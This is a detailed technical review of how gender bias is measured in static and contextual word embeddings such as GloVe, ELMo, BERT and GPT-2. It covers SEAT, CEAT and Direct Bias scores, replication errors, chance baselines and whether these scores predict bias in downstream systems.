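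Even SEAT's positive results need some care. The career test uses eight names of each gender and puts each name in eight plain sentences, giving 64 sentences per gender. The permutation test treats these as 64 separate pieces of evidence, although they concern only eight names. This makes small p-values more likely, and probably helps explain why May and colleagues found more significant results with sentences than with single words, even though the effect sizes tended to be smaller.

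### Which vector to take

A sentence vector mixes the word under test with the words around it. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed using the word's own vector within the sentence instead. For "This is Katie", they take the model's vector for "Katie". If BERT splits the name into pieces, they take the vector of the first piece.

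Each contextual model had 34 gender tests, counting the single-word, sentence and own-vector versions separately. GloVe had 22, because a static embedding has no own-vector version. One set of tests matched male and female names with the stereotyped occupations from WinoBias. The table shows the effect sizes for those occupations, followed by the share of all gender tests that were significant.

| Model | Word alone | Sentence vector | Word's own vector in the sentence | Gender tests significant |
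|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.59 | 1.48 | – | 0.73 |
| ELMo | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| BERT base | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| BERT large | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| GPT | −0.38 | 1.74 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 0.46 | −0.27 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

No contextual model has even half of GloVe's share of significant tests (last column), which seems to support the view that contextual models are less biased. The occupation scores, however, depend heavily on the choice of vector. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. BERT base has a small bias about occupations by its sentence vectors (0.30) and a large one by the words' own vectors (0.98). GPT changes even more, in the opposite direction. It is more biased than GloVe by its sentence vectors but almost neutral by its word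 vectors. GPT therefore ranks as much more biased than BERT base when only sentence vectors are used, and as less biased when only word vectors are used.

On the test of names and careers, BERT base scored −0.74 with sentence vectors and 0.67 with word vectors. Across all their tests, including those on race, Tan and Celis found 93 cases in which at least one of the two kinds of vector gave a significant result. Both kinds did so in 35 cases, only word vectors in 34, and only sentence vectors in 24. Tan and Celis recommend using both, since either can miss a bias that the other finds.

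Results can also differ when studies use the same type of vector. On the names and careers test with sentence vectors from BERT large, May and colleagues report 0.08, while Tan and Celis report −0.57 despite building on May and colleagues' code.

### An error in the ELMo results

ELMo had by far the lowest share of significant gender tests, with one of 34. Tan and Celis thought ELMo might lose the stereotypes attached to unfamiliar names because it builds their vectors from letters. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, found a simpler explanation when they tried to reproduce the results. Tan and Celis had reused May and colleagues' code, which mistakenly retrieved ELMo's character embeddings instead of its word vectors.

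After the correction, ELMo's score with sentence vectors rose from −0.38 to 1.38 for names and careers, and from 0.42 to 1.18 for flowers and insects. For names and occupations, Husse and Spitz obtained 1.39, where Tan and Celis had reported 0.06. GloVe scored 1.48 on the sentence version of that test, so the gap between the static embedding and ELMo nearly disappears. The comparison is approximate because Husse and Spitz used a cleaned-up set of sentences and did not rerun GloVe.

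BERT's score for names and careers also changed, from −0.34 in the original results to 1.05, and no coding error explains the change. Husse and Spitz attribute it to the cleaned-up sentences and to variations in the model. If they are right, fairly minor changes turned a weak association against the stereotype into a strong one in line with it. They also tested two models from 2022 on names and occupations. OPT scored 1.29 and BLOOM −0.29, so newer contextual models also differ in their level of bias on this test.

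The error also weakens part of the original case against SEAT. May and colleagues had cited ELMo's strange p-values on three tests of racial bias as a reason to distrust the method, but the faulty program produced those values. It did not cause the discrepancies for BERT and GPT. Husse and Spitz conclude that the published results agree better with one another once the errors are corrected, so some of the apparent unreliability came from the programming rather than the tests.

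### Thousands of scores instead of one

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, avoided plain sentences altogether. If a word has a different vector in every sentence, they reasoned, a model has a whole range of bias scores and researchers should measure that range. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws its sentences from 500 million comments posted on Reddit in 2014. For each word on WEAT's lists, the program picks a random sentence containing the word and takes the word's own vector. It then calculates WEAT's effect size from those vectors, and repeats the process 10,000 times with different sentences. The final score is a weighted average of the effect sizes d₁ to d₁₀₀₀₀:

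combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the estimated variance within one sample and σ² is the variance between samples, so noisier samples get less weight. The method comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers use it to combine studies whose true effects may differ.

| Association | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
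| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

Nine of the twelve results match the stereotype. Guo and Caliskan's tests also covered race, age and illness, and across all of them they ranked ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. This contradicts Tan and Celis, who had found the fewest significant results in ELMo, but the coding error explains at least part of the contradiction.

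ELMo may also rank highest partly because of how Guo and Caliskan extracted the vectors. They added together all of ELMo's layers, including the lowest, whose output for a word does not depend on the rest of the sentence. For the other three models, they used only the top layer. This made ELMo's vectors closer to static ones than vectors from its top layer alone would have been.

Guo and Caliskan found that the models with the most variable scores also had the lowest overall bias. They suggest that a vector closely fitted to its sentence carries less of the general stereotype. That may be true, but the effect size would fall even if the stereotype stayed the same, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the words' associations. In the earlier WEAT example, a gap of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.073 gave an effect size of 1.92. If the sentences pushed each word's association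 up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average gap over many words would still be 0.14, but the overall standard deviation would rise to about 0.124 and the effect size would fall to about 1.13. A static embedding has no variation between sentences, so a contextual model would look less biased than a static one with the same average gap.

CEAT scores also depend on which sentences are used. Guo and Caliskan repeated the tests using the same set of sentences for every model, and most scores changed little. But BERT's score for names and careers fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and its score for science rose from −0.07 to 0.17. Nearly all the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, but the 10,000 samples reuse the same short word lists, so these values don't show that other names would produce the same result. More samples also make tiny effects significant. Five of the tests were significant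 with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000.

CEAT can find bias with one word list and none with another. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) used CEAT on RoBERTa, a model like BERT but trained on more text. It found bias only with the list of names, careers and family words, where the effect size was about 0.5.

### How far the tests agree

If several tests measure the same bias, they should at least agree on where it is stronger. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, checked this for gender and occupations. They drew 20 random sets of stereotypically male and female occupations, ten of each, and scored BERT base on every set. They then changed one part of the test at a time and correlated the two versions' scores across the 20 sets. The correlation should be near 1 if both versions measure the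 same thing.

Changing the plain sentence was often enough to make the scores disagree. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words in a different order, but their scores from sentence vectors had a correlation of −0.07. For "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___", the correlation was −0.48, so the sets of occupations that looked more biased with one sentence tended to look less biased with the other.

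The word's own vector gave more consistent results. Delobelle and colleagues compared "This is the ___" with ten other sentences, including two in which they deliberately mentioned an engineer or a nurse. With sentence vectors, only four of the ten correlations were significant, and the highest was 0.67. With word vectors, seven were significant, ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. This is good evidence for Tan and Celis's choice of vector. Because some versions of the test agreed closely, the random sets of occupations evidently differed enough in bias for tests to agree about them. This answers a possible objection to the experiment, that sets drawn from one list might be too similar.

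The choice between the two kinds of vector had a large effect. In plain sentences, scores from BERT's sentence vectors had a correlation of 0.45 with scores from the first piece of each word. But taking the first piece of a split word gave nearly the same results as averaging all its pieces, with a correlation of 0.90.

Delobelle and colleagues also tested how neutral the plain sentences are, by comparing the probabilities that BERT gives to gendered words in the blank. They used relative entropy, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Compared with "This is the ___", the other seven sentences from SEAT scored between 0.05 and 0.22, while "The ___ is an engineer" scored 1.49. The plain sentences are therefore much closer to one another than to the engineer sentence, but their small differences still affect the bias scores.

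Finally, they compared whole methods across five models related to BERT. SEAT had a correlation of 0.81 with Tan and Celis's version of it. The log probability bias score had only weak negative correlations with three association tests, between −0.14 and −0.49. These figures are only suggestive, because with five models a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The signs are also hard to interpret, because on some of the measures a higher score doesn't mean more bias. But the figures give no reason to think that the two approaches would rank models in the same order.

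Later research has found the same sensitivity to wording in other kinds of test, such as *GRUFF*, the test of German pronouns. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) recommends varying the prompts when testing large language models for bias.

### What a noisy test can still find

One objection to this view is that a noisy test can still find real bias. Tan and Celis counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.01, so chance should produce about one significant result in a hundred tests. BERT base had 11 significant results in 34 tests, and GPT had 12. The repeated sentences and shared word lists inflate these counts, but probably not enough to explain all the significant results.

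Every significant result in Tan and Celis's study matched a stereotype, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their test is one-sided. An association in the opposite direction can never be significant, however strong. For example, GloVe's score of −1.31 on a test that paired male names with pleasant words could not count as significant, even though it means that GloVe strongly associated women's names with pleasantness.

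CEAT's results are better evidence because its p-values are two-sided. All four models associated men with careers and women with family, whether or not they were tested on the same sentences. Husse and Spitz reran CEAT and got almost the same scores, except on two tests that combined race and gender, for which they had used slightly different words. Bias also appears with other methods. Kurita and colleagues found it in BERT's word predictions, without using vectors. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, compared patterns of similarity between groups of words and found bias against Black women in both GloVe and BERT.

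This reply refutes the view that the tests show nothing, but it doesn't help rank the two kinds of model, because a ranking depends on low scores as well as high ones. If GloVe scores 1.59 on occupations and BERT base scores 0.98, both probably associate occupations with gender. The difference of 0.61 could come from a weaker stereotype in BERT, from variation between sentences or from the choice of vector. Changing only the vector moved BERT base's score by 0.68.

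The same problem affects attempts to remove bias. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, trained BERT further to weaken the links between gendered words and other nouns. The original model showed significant bias on most of their SEAT tests, but the altered model showed none on four of six. They took this as a sign that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT. The result doesn't prove that, since successful debiasing would have looked the same. But if a test can't show that bias is absent, researchers can't use it to find out whether they have removed the bias or only hidden it.

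Delobelle and colleagues recommend combining a score that doesn't use vectors, such as the log probability bias score, with Tan and Celis's version of the association test. They also advise researchers to test the finished application, because that is where a biased model can affect people.

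## Whether a smaller cosine score means less bias

The claim that contextual embeddings are less biased rests largely on two Direct Bias scores: 0.03 for ELMo, measured by Basta and colleagues, and 0.08 for word2vec, which they took from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Direct Bias is the average absolute cosine between occupation words and the gender direction, so ELMo's lower score means that its occupation words are, on average, closer to perpendicular to that direction. They aren't necessarily less gendered, because a cosine also depends on how many dimensions the vectors have, how evenly they spread through the space, and how the researcher found the gender direction.

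### The score that chance alone produces

A word unrelated to gender will almost never have a cosine of exactly zero with the gender direction. Because Direct Bias ignores signs, these small accidental cosines add up instead of cancelling. Researchers still usually treat zero as the score for no bias, as *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (2022) does for medical terms.

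A short calculation, which does not come from any of the studies discussed here, shows how large the resulting score would be. Take a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in d dimensions, and rotate the axes so that the gender direction lies along the first one. The cosine is then simply the vector's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d. With hundreds of dimensions, the coordinate very nearly follows a bell curve centred on zero, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Therefore

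expected |cos| ≈ √(2/π) × 1/√d = √(2/(πd))

The average absolute cosine between random vectors is 0.046 in the 300 dimensions of word2vec. It is 0.025 in a layer of ELMo as Peters and colleagues built it, which has 1,024 dimensions, 512 for each reading direction. The two embeddings would therefore differ by 0.021 even if occupations had nothing to do with gender in either, which is about two-fifths of the reported gap of 0.05.

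Allowing for chance narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since word2vec's score is 1.7 times its chance level and ELMo's is 1.2 times its own. But this ranking isn't robust. In Basta's thesis, ELMo scored 0.05 on sentences from the European Parliament, which is twice its chance level and so higher than word2vec's score relative to chance. Basta and colleagues also don't state which of ELMo's layers they used in 2019. If they joined all three, the vectors had 3,072 dimensions and a chance level of 0.014, and ELMo's 2019 score of 0.03 would also be about twice chance.

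The number of dimensions affects Direct Bias in practice as well as in theory. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram embeddings of different sizes on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. Direct Bias fell towards zero as they added dimensions. Cosines between randomly chosen words shrank too, so the researchers attribute the decline to how cosines behave in high-dimensional spaces, not to a loss of bias. The order of the occupations, from most male to most female, was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards. When they compared embeddings trained on different texts, the number of dimensions often affected the score more than the text did, and could change whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased.

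### Vectors that crowd together

The formula assumes that vectors point in all directions equally often. In real embeddings they don't, so 0.046 and 0.025 are reference points rather than the exact scores of an unbiased model.

Researchers call this unevenness *anisotropy* and usually measure it by the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which is zero if the vectors spread evenly. Ethayarajh found that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except ELMo's lowest, which does not use the rest of the sentence. In the crowded layers, even unrelated words have a high cosine. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) used the same procedure to measure anisotropy in static and contextual models. The second column below gives their averages.

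| Model | Average cosine between random vectors | Remaining share of a cosine with the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 97% |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 90% |
| BERT | 0.821 | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 21% |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much crowding could lower Direct Bias. It assumes that all vectors have the same length and that each is the sum of a part common to all words and a part of its own. If random words have an average cosine of ρ, the common part makes up a fraction ρ of the squared length, so the word's own part has √(1 − ρ) of the full length. The common part largely cancels in the gender direction, which comes from subtracting one word's vector from another's. But it remains in the occupation's vector, and the added length shrinks the cosine to √(1 − ρ) of what it would be without the common part. An occupation whose own part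 has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction would score about 0.078 in word2vec and 0.034 in BERT, even though the stereotype is the same.

Crowding can also raise the score if the subtraction doesn't fully remove the common part. Suppose that in BERT the common part had a cosine of 0.1 with the gender direction. Every word would then get a cosine of about 0.09 from the common part alone, which is more than word2vec's score. All occupations, as well as words such as "table", would appear to lean towards the same gender.

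Crowding is probably not the main reason for ELMo's low score. If it were, ELMo's lowest layer, which is not crowded, should have a clearly higher Direct Bias than the other two, but Basta found only slight differences between the layers. For BERT and GPT-2, where the crowding is severe, a raw Direct Bias score means little without a correction for crowding.

In transformers, much of the crowding comes from very few dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each dimension contributes to the cosine between random words. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, a single dimension out of 768 contributed over 99%. They then deleted the largest contributor from each model and recomputed the cosines. The new cosines explained 99.8% of the variation in the old ones in word2vec, but only 21% in BERT's last layer and less than 5% in the layer below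 it, so a cosine in these BERT layers mostly reflects one dimension.

These "rogue" dimensions affect the model's behaviour much less than they affect the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero, the ones that dominated the cosines were not the ones that most changed the model's word predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. Standardising the vectors (subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation) largely stopped these dimensions from dominating the cosines and brought the cosines closer to people's judgements of which words are similar.

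Ono and colleagues used a stronger correction called *whitening*, which also removes correlations between dimensions, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran ten WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. On the test for an association of men with science and women with the arts, word2vec showed a significant association before whitening and BERT did not. After whitening, only BERT did, and its effect size had risen from 0.48 to 1.15.

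Some of the 22 changes are probably results that were already near the threshold, since the gender tests have only eight words per list. Others are too large for that explanation. GPT-2's effect size for associating musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05, and only the second figure makes sense. However, whitening can distort rankings of models because it enlarges directions in which the vectors hardly vary. A model whose vectors vary very little with gender could therefore look as biased as one whose vectors vary a lot with it.

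### A gender direction that misses gender

In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for a score meant to measure how biased an embedding is. A score is *comparable* if its highest and lowest possible values are the same whatever vectors a model gives to the gender words. It is *trustworthy* if it equals its no-bias value when, and only when, every word tested is equally similar to the female words and the male words.

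Direct Bias is comparable in this sense because it always runs from 0 to 1. But this requirement does not ensure that 0.03 in ELMo and 0.03 in word2vec represent the same amount of bias, just as a 60 on one exam may not be equivalent to a 60 on another, even if both are marked from 0 to 100.

Direct Bias is not trustworthy, because principal component analysis can give the wrong line as the gender direction. Schröder and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. In a version with simple numbers, one pair has its female word at (−1, 2) and its male word at (1, −2), and another pair has them at (−1, −2) and (1, 2). Both female words are on the left and both male words are on the right, so the consistent difference between the genders is horizontal. But the words in each pair are twice as far apart vertically, with the female word on top in one pair and the male word on top in the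 other. Principal component analysis finds the line of greatest variation, even if the gender difference along it reverses from one pair to the next, so it gives the vertical line.

| Occupation | Average cosine with female words | Average cosine with male words | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At (1, 0) | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The neutral occupation gets the highest possible score and the biased one gets the lowest.

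Such an extreme error is unlikely in the Google News vectors, where Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 between the ten pair differences. It is a more serious risk in BERT. Schröder and colleagues compared the differences for 25 pairs in the smaller BERT model and found that most had little in common. The first principal component mainly reflected two pairs that were very unlike the other 23. Leaving out those two pairs made the component represent the rest better.

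Basta and colleagues checked that ELMo's first component accounted for much more variation than the others, but this doesn't show that the pairs agree, because the wrong line in the two-dimensional example accounts for 80% of the variation. A direction that had little to do with gender would give a Direct Bias near the chance level, and ELMo's score of 0.03 is not far above that. ELMo's direction is probably more closely related to gender than that, because Basta and colleagues swapped gendered words within the same sentence, but they did not report how well the pairs agreed.

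Direct Bias also uses only one direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* cites earlier research that found gender information spread over hundreds of directions, and Zhao and colleagues found two gender directions in ELMo's occupation vectors. If ELMo spreads gender more widely than word2vec does, one direction will capture less of it, and ELMo will score lower for that reason alone.

WEAT has similar problems. Its association for a single word is trustworthy, but it can't be compared across models because its highest possible value depends on how far apart a model places the average female word and the average male word. Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 to 5.206 in ten models. (The distance can't exceed 2 if all vectors are scaled to length 1, as the formula requires, so they must not have scaled them for at least some models.) WEAT's effect size is comparable across models but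 isn't trustworthy. In a compressed version of BERT, Schröder and colleagues chose one set of job titles that separated clearly into male and female, and a larger set in which the two groups overlapped slightly. The clearly separated set had the smaller effect size.

### Text, sentences and word frequency

Even if both scores measured bias perfectly, the gap could reflect differences in how occupations are described in the models' training texts, Google News for word2vec and the One Billion Word Benchmark for ELMo. ELMo's score also depends on the test sentences, and Basta and colleagues removed those with obvious gendered words. A word2vec vector is fixed after training, so it still reflects how often "he" and "she" appeared near the occupation in the training text.

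Word frequency can also produce a gender lean in static embeddings. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia so that no word had any real connection with its neighbours. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on five such copies and compared each word's average cosine with female words to its average cosine with male words. Frequent words still leaned male, strongly from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. The likely cause is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the text and "she" only 3.5 million, and embeddings place words of similar frequency closer together.

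This effect probably explains little of word2vec's 0.08. In the published Google News vectors, Valentini and colleagues found a strong male lean only among the 100 most frequent words, which include few occupations. But the effect is another reason not to assume that an unbiased embedding would score zero. They did not test contextual models, so their results don't show whether ELMo has the same problem.

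### Direct Bias in BERT

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) measured Direct Bias in BERT itself. They used the smaller BERT model, the ten pairs of gendered words from the original method and a list of 320 occupations. For each word, they added the vectors from BERT's last four layers and, where BERT splits the word, the vectors of its pieces. They apparently gave BERT the words on their own, since they mention no sentences. The Direct Bias score was 0.0509.

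| | word2vec | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Google News | One Billion Word Benchmark | Wikipedia and books |
| Dimensions | 300 | 1,024 per layer | 768 |
| Input for each occupation | None (fixed vector) | News sentences | Apparently the word alone |
| Direct Bias | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.051 |
| Chance level | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Direct Bias divided by chance level | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

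BERT's raw score is well below word2vec's, but relative to chance the two are almost the same, so this evidence doesn't support extending the ELMo result to contextual embeddings in general. The BERT figure also has weaknesses. The crowding in BERT's upper layers may have distorted it in either direction, and Schröder and colleagues found the unreliable gender direction in the same model. The list of occupations also includes words such as "actress", "waitress", "nun" and "dad", which should lean towards one gender and so raise the score. Basta and colleagues used the same published list for ELMo.

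Babaeianjelodar and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on ten labelled text datasets, 20 times each. In their table, Direct Bias rose for all ten datasets, although they write that it rose for eight. The largest increase, to 0.1271, came from training BERT to predict a person's gender from other people's replies to that person's posts. This is plausible because the task rewards a model for making gender prominent.

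Other increases are hard to explain as newly learned stereotypes. Training BERT to recognise grammatical sentences, using examples from linguistics books and articles, raised the score to 0.0963. Training it on only 636 lines about what pronouns refer to raised the score to 0.0753, although BERT's accuracy on that task was 52%, about as good as guessing. Training it on comments chosen for their toxicity raised the score less, to 0.0628. Further training probably rearranged the vectors, which changed their cosines with the gender direction regardless of what the text said about men and women.

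### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start by training a static and a contextual model on the same text. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues planned to do this with word2vec and BERT in future work. The two models should also have the same number of dimensions, or the researchers should reduce the larger vectors to match. Mirzaev and colleagues suggest such a reduction to test whether high-dimensional embeddings only appear to have little bias.

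Comparing a static model with a contextual one also requires the same kind of vector for each word. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) converts contextual vectors into a static vector for each word, then applies the same cosine measure to both models. Ono and colleagues did this by averaging a word's vectors over as many as 20 sentences. Averaging removes much of what the individual sentences contribute, so the score reflects the word's overall gender association, which may differ from that of the vector a program would receive in a given sentence. A study could report scores for both the averaged vector and the vectors from individual sentences.

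The occupations should be the same too, without "actress" and "dad". The researchers should also find the gender direction in the same way, check that the word pairs agree on it, and show how much the result depends on the chosen words. Mirzaev and colleagues tested this dependence by recalculating Direct Bias on repeated random samples from their word lists. An embedding trained on Reddit's politics forum scored higher than one trained on its pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between samples. The programming forum's score was higher by more than that variation.

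Most importantly, each model needs its own baseline, and none of the three Direct Bias scores has one. One baseline is the Direct Bias of random words that are about as common as the occupations but unrelated to gender. Suppose occupations scored 0.08 in a static model and 0.03 in a contextual one, while the random words scored 0.06 and 0.01. The contextual model would have the lower Direct Bias, but its occupations would be three times as gendered as its random words, compared with a third more gendered in the static model.

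The other baseline keeps the occupations and replaces the gender direction. The researchers would build many directions the same way from random pairs of words, then count how many give the occupations a score at least as high. If most did, the occupations would be no more tied to gender than to an arbitrary contrast such as "lamp" and "Tuesday". Both baselines use the model's real vectors, so they account for crowding and rogue dimensions, which the chance formula leaves out.

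Researchers could introduce a known amount of bias to test whether equal scores represent equal bias, which baselines can't show. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), Schröder, Schulz and colleagues retrained BERT on deliberately biased text to check several scores against the bias they had introduced. If researchers trained a static and a contextual model on the same series of increasingly biased texts, they could see how much each model's score rises for the same change in the text.

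## Whether embedding scores predict what a system does

A lower bias score helps job applicants only if the system built on the embedding also treats men and women more equally. *Embedding scores*, meaning bias measures computed from a model's vectors or word probabilities alone, have mostly been poor predictors of how a system behaves. They predict better when the score and the system's task involve nearly the same words.

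### What a valid test needs

A valid test compares embedding scores with the results of an *application test*, which measures whether a working system treats people or sentences differently by gender. The researcher builds the same system on many models with different embedding scores, then calculates the correlation between those scores and the systems' gender gaps. Two models aren't enough, because any two points lie on a straight line. Zhao and colleagues compared only two coreference systems, one using GloVe and one using both GloVe and ELMo, and the systems differed in much besides bias. It is better to start from one embedding and raise or lower its bias while changing as little else as possible.

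In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) changed the bias in embeddings from word2vec and from fastText, a similar method that builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. They did this in two ways. Before training, they removed sentences from the text, either ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken the stereotype or ones about male housekeepers to strengthen it. After training, they moved vectors such as those for "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. They avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it could change the bias score without changing much else.

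After each change, they recalculated WEAT and trained a new system on the altered vectors. Some systems did coreference resolution, which they tested on WinoBias, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For each system, they measured the gap between groups in precision (how many of the system's positive answers are right) and in recall (how many of the true cases it finds). Across hundreds of trained systems, no relationship held throughout:

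| Task | Relationship between WEAT and the system's gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall. For recall, positive after moving vectors and negative after removing sentences |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive, and negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | No consistent relationship |

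The English WEAT tests measured whether words for men are closer to careers, mathematics and science. There is little reason to expect that to affect how well a program recognises abuse of women, so the hate speech result is not very surprising. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests themselves. With these lists, the correlations with WinoBias were moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection remained weak or absent. A low score did not rule out bias even for coreference, where an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, or 10 points on the 100-point scale.

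### Nineteen contextual models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 published models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their embedding scores included CEAT and Kurita and colleagues' log probability score. They used both to measure how closely each group's words were associated with pleasant and unpleasant ones. Two of the four application tests measured how often a classifier flagged harmless comments that mention a group. The other two had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia and rated the results for toxicity (abusive language) or sentiment.

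They calculated how much each measure varied between groups, so a positive correlation means that models with a larger disparity on one measure tend to have a larger disparity on the other. These are the correlations for gender:

| Application test | CEAT | CEAT with toxic words | Log probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| False alarms, hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
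| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. Seven models were unsuitable for generating text, so the last two rows cover only 12, which raises the threshold to about 0.58. Only the 0.91 exceeds it. The other figures don't rule out a relationship, since a sample this small would often miss a moderate one. None of these tasks concerns occupations, so the study is only indirect evidence about a hiring system.

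### Why scores and systems disagree

Fine-tuning is a common explanation for the weak correlations, but it can't account for all of them. Developers usually fine-tune a contextual model by training it further on their own task, so the vectors in the finished system may differ from the ones the researcher scored. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the vectors fixed while training each system, so fine-tuning can't explain the results for static embeddings. It also doesn't explain the weak correlations for generated text, because Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models only for the classification tasks. Even if the vectors stay the same, a system can learn bias from its own training data. It can also learn to ignore bias in the vectors, as the coreference system with gender-swapped training data did.

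A mismatch between the score and the task explains more. CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 when Cao and colleagues replaced its pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones. The choice of test sentences can matter as much. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an embedding score that had correlated strongly with several application measures when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The score explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application measure when calculated on WinoBias instead.

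Noise weakens correlations too. If reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same thing, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the application test)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4, which is not significant with 19 models. Reliability may be even lower for some embedding scores, since reordering the words of a test sentence made Delobelle and colleagues' scores disagree. A noisy score could therefore measure a real cause of discrimination and still fail to predict it. But such a score is no more useful for choosing between two models than one that measures the wrong thing.

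### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of occupational gender bias in an application that uses real text. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They measured the *true positive rate*, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there, separately for women and men.

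One of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 0.116

A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would see a group even more male than the profession. If a second classifier with the same error rates searched only that group, women's share would fall to about 9.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this repeated use and found that the imbalance kept growing.

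"Bias in Bios" compared three ways of representing a biography to predict the person's occupation: a record of which words it contains, an average of its fastText vectors, and a recurrent network trained on the task. For each, the researchers correlated the gap in true positive rates (women's minus men's) with women's share of the occupation. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained the classifiers. In a separate experiment, they removed first names and swapped the other gender words to see how many predictions changed.

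| Representation | Correlation with women's share | After deleting gender words | Predictions changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of static vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The surgeon figures come from the first row, which uses no embedding. Its correlation is almost the same as the one for static vectors, so a classifier can learn this bias entirely from its training biographies. But the embedding does make some difference, since swapping "she" for "he" changed more than twice as many predictions with averaged static vectors as with either alternative.

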